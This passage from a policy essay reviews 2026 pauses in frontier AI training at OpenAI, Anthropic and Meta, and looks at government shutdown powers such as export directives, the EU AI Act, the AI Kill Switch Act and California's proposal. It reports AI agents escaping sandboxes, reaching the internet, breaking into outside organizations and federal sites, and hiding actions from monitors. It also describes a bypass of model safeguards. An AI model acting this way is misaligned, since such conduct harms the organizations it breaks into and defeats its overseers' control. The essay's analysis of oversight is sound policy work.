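However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses besides the model's refusals, including abuse classifiers and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. The calculation shows only that a refusal rate above 90% is not enough to establish whether a model is safe to sell.

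That is partly why OpenAI limited who could use Astra's full abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers would include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

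Critics of how OpenAI handled the duty object to its timing. Several safety experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt in July. OpenAI has said it assessed Sol and its earlier models as High. But by 25 July it had stopped all training and inference for the internal model most closely involved in the breach. So even if the experts are right, OpenAI nearly met the duty for that model, without declaring it Critical.

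OpenAI's stated plans for Astra raise a stronger objection. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company said in early August that it would eventually release the model. That was about three weeks before it finished assessing how dangerous Astra was. The assessment could still have changed the date and the safeguards, but OpenAI was already treating release as the expected outcome.

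The Critical finding may not have caused much of the delay. Fortune reports that the release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". If that is right, OpenAI would have lost most of that time even with a High rating for Astra.

OpenAI also chose the date of each step, so it could finish the safeguards before making the finding that would have required it to wait for them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason, and its engineers did need time to test the model. But another company could delay its finding deliberately and still comply with the same wording. A rule requiring a halt once the company could no longer rule out the threshold would have stopped all Astra development on 7 August, instead of only the work that fell short of the new controls.

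With Astra, OpenAI never had to choose between leaving an expensive model unused for months and lowering its standard. A harder test would be a model that it could not make safe enough within a few weeks, because it would then face that choice.

### How the September pause began and ended

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training that was supposed to be working offline exploited a configuration error and got onto the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model then reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

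In response to the July breach, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet, but kept a few for routine purposes such as recording measurements and checking passwords. In August, it judged its safeguards sufficient. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses, and within days they found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected.

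KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, suggests a different cause. It reports that OpenAI decided on Friday 25 September to pause, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. Transluce, an independent evaluator, had separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

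By OpenAI's count, the pause began 11 days before 1 October, on 20 September. AP may have been describing the public announcement, or OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and the rest of its frontier work later that week. The wider pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days.

Customers kept their access to Astra throughout the pause. On 29 September, with training still paused, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card, the document that sets out the model's safety tests. The section covered "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A company can consider one model safe enough to sell and the next too risky to train, because the released model has had more safety training. Still, the revenue from Astra made the pause much easier to afford.

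OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It restarted RL training and internal inference on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For those 22 days, outsiders who had read about the pause had no reason to think it was over.

The pause produced security improvements. OpenAI's attacking agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and now trains frontier models without internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone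 knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released the fix.

In its summary of the results, OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open whether a more capable or more persistent agent could reach the internet undetected with some effort.

The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, said they had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also set its own tests for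 the restart and judged the results, whereas the Salem reactor's operator had to pass tests set by the regulator when the reactor restarted in 1983.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days before training resumed. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the new model's ability against its unauthorized behavior. This suggests that staff below the top of the company can prompt a pause, at least when the pause is a delayed release. OpenAI gave up potential sales of the new model, but it kept the original Astra available and released another model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

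### What Anthropic and Meta stopped

Anthropic's first pauses of the summer also followed security incidents. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organizations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

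Halting the cyber evaluations protected other companies from further accidents. But developers use these evaluations to learn whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, so during the halt Anthropic had less of the evidence it would need to decide on a larger stop.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company. KTVU reports that Irregular, a firm testing the model for Meta, had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. In September, Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model when he played down the need for a general slowdown. A company can therefore present a voluntary pause as evidence that pauses don't need to be mandatory.

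Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident led to it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei announced it eleven days after the largest share listing on record. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that would better protect its model weights. UNN reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

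Amodei considers six weeks a long delay. StanislavKrym quotes him as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led another US company by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese developer.

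Others thought the delay far too short. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If the problem needs even five years, Anthropic's six weeks would be about 2% of that time.

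techtrenches.dev asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened at all. The company alone knew the original start date, it will know first when training begins, and it decides when the safety work is finished. The article does concede that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus of 26 October already said that the company had "recently" delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month.

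Investors had known about the delay for five weeks when Amodei announced it publicly. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but funds that track MSCI's indexes also had to buy them that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence that markets tolerate short delays, and it provides little evidence of how they would react to a stop with no end date.

The article also criticizes Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, and decides for itself what counts as such. The boundary is unclear even to someone acting in good faith. For example, a model that learns to find errors in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his company's. UNN attributes the difference to investors who want new models as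 soon as possible.

Anthropic also kept releasing new products as usual for most of the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share listing. The company has since suspended general release of some newer models, a decision Amodei called costly, according to Scripps News. Unlike the training delay, the suspension withholds models that customers could otherwise buy now.

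### Halting is quicker than holding

This is good evidence that a frontier developer can halt valuable work quickly. OpenAI paused parts of its Astra work the day after staff concluded that the model might be Critical, despite a competitive market and a flagship product only weeks from release. The pause also showed that a large developer would interrupt frontier training for safety reasons, which was reasonable to doubt before 2026.

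There is much less evidence that developers can maintain a stop. OpenAI's general pauses in training lasted two weeks or less, and Anthropic planned a six-week delay. No company gave up a line of research, withdrew its existing products, or stopped for long enough to run short of money. Every pause left the company better prepared to build a stronger model, so executives could support a pause without questioning whether to build that model.

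Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong. Pausing after the harm is tolerable when victims can largely repair it, as with stolen credentials and damaged servers, but it would not be tolerable if a system's first serious failure were irreversible. Among the cases with detailed accounts, only the early August pause and Anthropic's November delays began with a capability test or a general concern, and all the cases involved systems that Anthropic and OpenAI still considered controllable.

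None of those systems was a superintelligence, which affects both the danger and how much a developer gives up by stopping. By most estimates, the first company to build a superintelligence would gain far more than the first to sell a better coding model, so the temptation to continue would be greater. A developer that waits two weeks to fix its sandboxes has shown that it will pause when it gives up little by doing so.

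The public also sees only the pauses that companies disclose, and rarely learns when they decided against one. In June, OpenAI staff saw suspicious activity in a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Outsiders therefore can't use a list of known pauses to work out how often a developer stops when it should.

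### Pressure without an order

No known order or legal penalty forced any of the pauses in the table. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's two August statements do not mention a demand from a regulator or notice of a penalty.

But the developers were under government scrutiny. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. OpenAI has also had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of those organizations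 might consider suing.

A company in that position has a legal reason to pause even if nobody threatens it. If its agents broke into another company's servers while it was still investigating the last break-in, its lawyers would find the second one much harder to excuse. Executives can also cite a public pause when legislators ask why they shouldn't pass a law. The pauses that followed incidents therefore can't show whether concern about safety alone would have been enough.

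OpenAI kept the two-week RL pause secret, which is evidence against the idea that it was acting mainly for show. If it had wanted credit with the public or Congress, it would probably have announced the pause when it began. The October restart is evidence for the idea, because OpenAI had publicized the stop in September while it was under pressure, and then resumed without telling anyone for three weeks.

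Pressure explains Anthropic's November delay less well. No incident had made the company defend itself, and it had decided on the delay by 26 October. Lotz describes growing calls for AI restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to change, so fear of legislation could have played some part. But Amodei was asking for a law stricter than his company's own practice. A more plausible commercial motive is that the delay would make his call for a binding rule more convincing, and such a rule would slow his rivals too.

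The companies also faced pressure from investors and competitors not to pause. Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion by the time it announced the delay, and Lotz notes that both companies acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. A pause made under pressure from both sides is harder to attribute to either. thezvi thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and is sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders can't easily see.

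The Mythos delay may be the best evidence of a voluntary pause, because it began months before the summer's breaches and the inquiries that followed. It lasted about four months, and Amodei estimated that the company lost much of its lead as a result. However, the company delayed only the release, which did not necessarily limit internal use.

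## Government power to order a stop

In June 2026 the US government used a power meant for controlling exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, with added classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

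The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

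The government cited national security but did not publish the directive or name the statute behind it. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was also a poor fit for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, it could have obeyed while still serving every American, including any who knew how to bypass the safeguards.

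The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

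Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass harmless, and the government did not disclose its reasons, so outsiders can't tell which was right.

The restrictions ended in stages. Officials had loosened those on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, restored access on 30 June and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

During the same period, in late June, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, delaying general release until 9 July. The request was based on voluntary testing agreements, which by May also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. But the government had just taken a rival's product off the market in an evening, and that probably put more pressure on OpenAI than the agreements did.

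Both companies complied, so neither case shows what the government could do about a developer that refused.

### Powers already in force

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier AI, about a week before the Fable directive. It recognizes the risks of frontier models and agents but doesn't specify who may halt one. One clause bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before development. Another directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution can only follow a break-in.

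The White House accord of September 2026 gave the government no new legal power. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from early December, describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external auditors.

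The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring, policing or medical devices, rather than by how capable the model is. Perez notes that the Act rarely specifies who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe state. The National Law Review reported that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

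The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to frontier developers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores these demands risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have trouble using the Act against a training run.

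Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. That wording, too, concerns services people already use rather than models in training.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules requiring large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let DHS order a shutdown. Congress has long required companies to build in means of control. In 1893, for example, it made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

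The bill covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company could therefore train an extremely dangerous model, use it only internally, and fall outside the bill. DHS would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so it could close this gap by rule.

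Before DHS could order a stop, it would have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of these:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

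Only the second requires that someone be harmed, so the bill could allow an early stop. But all four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because developers would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order, but the most serious incident of 2026 began during this kind of testing.

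Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable directive. The bill's text only weakly supports this. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped to the internet. OpenAI could answer that the bill puts no such limit on "other structured testing." In the Fable case, people had found a way to misuse a model, which is probably not a covered incident.

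Lieu told a conference in October that people must be able to switch off a system that turns out to have unexpected abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His bill would ensure that the company can do so, but it would not let DHS order a shutdown because of an unexpected ability alone, so the bill could not enforce a capability threshold.

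Once DHS had determined that an incident had occurred, it could order any proportionate response, including an end to inference or to customers' access. The bill never mentions ending a training run. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check, on site if necessary. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it did not, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill has no rule for when an order ends.

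A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order to withdraw everything it sells would be about a ninth of the revenue it kept by doing so. The fine alone would not deter a company that considered only money, but the attorney general could also sue, and executives who defied a judge could go to jail.

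On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In early December lawmakers had not agreed on which AI proposals could become law.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

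### California tries again

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The federal bill applies much later, once a product is earning money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

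Newsom changed his position after the incidents of 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the kill-switch idea in September. In November, his administration published recommendations that would let the state itself order an emergency shutdown.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. It could therefore order a stop before any harm had occurred. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Much of what the federal bill lacks is in these three requirements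 for officials.

The power is meant as a backup for when a developer "cannot or will not" contain a dangerous system, as Saxena puts it in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On 23 November Newsom said he wanted the legislature to pass the plan within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, which would give them about 16 days. Congress could also intervene. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would as introduced have barred states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, but one of its authors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

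| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | What officials could halt | Would it have covered OpenAI's July tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Used in June | An undisclosed national security concern | Foreign nationals' access | Only by barring foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | A model's availability in the EU | Probably not; it largely exempts testing before release |
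| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | An incident outside structured testing | Inference, customers' access or the whole system | Doubtful |
| California's proposal | Drafted but not passed | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | A model, by the least restrictive means | Possibly, if the state had known in time |

### What Perez's two studies measured

Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez kept in his first study. He used two language models to code the incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance, and to judge whether a stop had been feasible.

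Fixing the protocol first makes it harder for a researcher to adjust the categories to get the answer he wants. Using two models catches some coding errors, but the models probably learned from much of the same text, so both could misread a case in the same way. Whether a stop was feasible is also a judgement about something that didn't happen, often based on a short news report.

A database of harms tends to leave out systems that were stopped before they hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 systems malfunction, operators stop 600 before they cause harm, and nobody stops 320 of the remaining 400. The database would show that 80% went unstopped, although the figure for all malfunctions was 32%. Perez's figure therefore describes systems that had already caused reported harm, and is a poor guide to how often operators intervene in general.

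In his second study, seven of forty AI governance instruments contained binding requirements about stopping. That share depends on which instruments he chose, and many AI laws have another purpose, such as disclosure. It is more telling that none of the forty fully explained how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping a system at every site where it can be halted, and an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. The emergency power would matter if a developer refused an order or had lost control of a copy. The federal bill would bind companies that operate a model and sell access to it, so it might not cover the owner of the building where the model runs. Perez also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence, and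 essential services to have fallbacks that don't depend on AI, in case a stop fails.

### Whether governments could use the power well

Officials with the legal power to stop a model would still have to decide when to use it. In June the US government relied on a method found by Amazon's researchers, even though it and Britain's AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials can have early access to a model and still miss a flaw that later alarms them.

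The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS demand documents and testimony, but it would not place inspectors inside a company before an incident. California would rely on licensed auditors, who would have continuing access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Those auditors would need protection from pressure by the companies they examine. METR's Rif Saurous told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's panel suggested that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

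Officials also need to hear about an incident while they can still affect it. The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. By then the intrusion had been over for three weeks, and OpenAI had already shut down the last known copy of the model. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California would cut its 15-day limit to 48 hours for most safety incidents and keep its 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Even those limits would have started too late in July, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report until a week after the attack began.

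To stop a model whose developer won't cooperate, a government has to find the chips it runs on. This should be easiest for the large data centers that hold most of the world's AI computing power. The US record with smaller and foreign operators is less encouraging. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026, when it also moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers.

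Borders also limit these powers. The June directive affected users everywhere because Anthropic controls the servers from the United States, but it could not have affected a Chinese developer. The European Commission could remove an American model from the European market, but the model could keep running in Texas and helping to build its successor.

### An off switch before a halt

Researchers at MIRI think governments should build the capacity to stop AI development well before they agree on whether to use it, and then use it for an international halt. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, bases its plan on a draft agreement between states. The states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also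 inspect one another and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. People could keep using today's models.

The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. Once a dangerous model had been trained, no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

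A limit on computing also weakens over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need about 3,700 after three years at the slowest rate (100,000 ÷ 3³). At the fastest rate, it would need about 28 after two years (100,000 ÷ 60²), and inspectors would have to find something the size of a cupboard. The plan therefore also restricts research, which may be the hardest part to accept. One way to enforce this would be to keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

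Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued improvement in training efficiency, new approaches that need far less computing, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that operates autonomously. He considers political obstacles, such as company influence and states' refusal of inspections, reversible. On this view, a developer that declines to train a dangerous model also preserves governments' option to restrain AI, but only until a rival trains one.

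His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model creates a difficulty for the plan because it includes any model that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that counts as substantial, models that meet the definition may already exist. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

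The plan also needs rival states to trust each other's data centers, including military ones. If they don't trust the monitoring equipment, Barnett's last resort is to switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. Everyone would then also lose the economic benefit of existing models. He acknowledges that the full system is less useful to governments willing to accept lower assurance, and therefore less safety.

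In Congress, Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A US statute would take the decision away from American developers but not foreign ones. Without an agreement like Barnett's, the United States would be like a single company that stops while its rivals continue.

### Who should hold the switch

Some opponents of a government kill switch want companies to have one instead. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). An administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. It could also privately threaten a shutdown to get something unrelated from the company.

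The Fable directive makes this worry more credible, but it also weakens the case for leaving the law as it is. Officials shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing an order, citing a statute or giving detailed evidence. A law that required specific findings, a prompt hearing before a judge and published reasons would be harder to abuse than the powers officials already have. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly meets this standard, because it requires a finding and a report to Congress but sets no deadline for the court to rule and doesn't require officials to publish their reasons. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

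Officials will also sometimes stop a harmless model. A company tends to stop too rarely because it would lose revenue, while others bear most of the harm if it continues. A government doesn't lose that revenue, so it could stop systems too often. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running partly to save its owner money, so regulators don't always lean toward caution. Partial measures reduce the harm from mistaken orders. The federal bill would have DHS consider throttling a system, disabling one ability, or moving essential services to an earlier version. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order.

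Concern about China has shaped what Congress is willing to consider. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, supports a kill switch but opposes a moratorium because "China's not going to stop". Lieu also rejects a slowdown. A power to shut down one malfunctioning system fits that view, and may even help American companies sell to cautious customers. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made this case for Lieu's bill by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The bill wouldn't stop a race to superintelligence because its supporters in Congress want the race to continue, with a way to shut down a system that malfunctions.

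Bill Gates objects on technical grounds that a kill switch is "not enough" without continuous automated monitoring. OpenAI's slow detection in July supports his view, though somebody must still have the authority to act on what a monitor finds.

None of these powers would help if the government didn't want to use them. The Trump administration forced Fable 5 offline three days after its release over concerns about foreigners' access to a powerful tool. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the administration issued no known order. An order might have added little, since OpenAI was already shutting down the model by the time the public learned of its role. But the different responses suggest that officials saw the first case as a national security matter and the second as OpenAI's own problem.

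Voters seem more willing to support a stop. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Legislators could require officials to order a shutdown whenever certain conditions are met. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary of homeland security order one after an incident, but does not require it.
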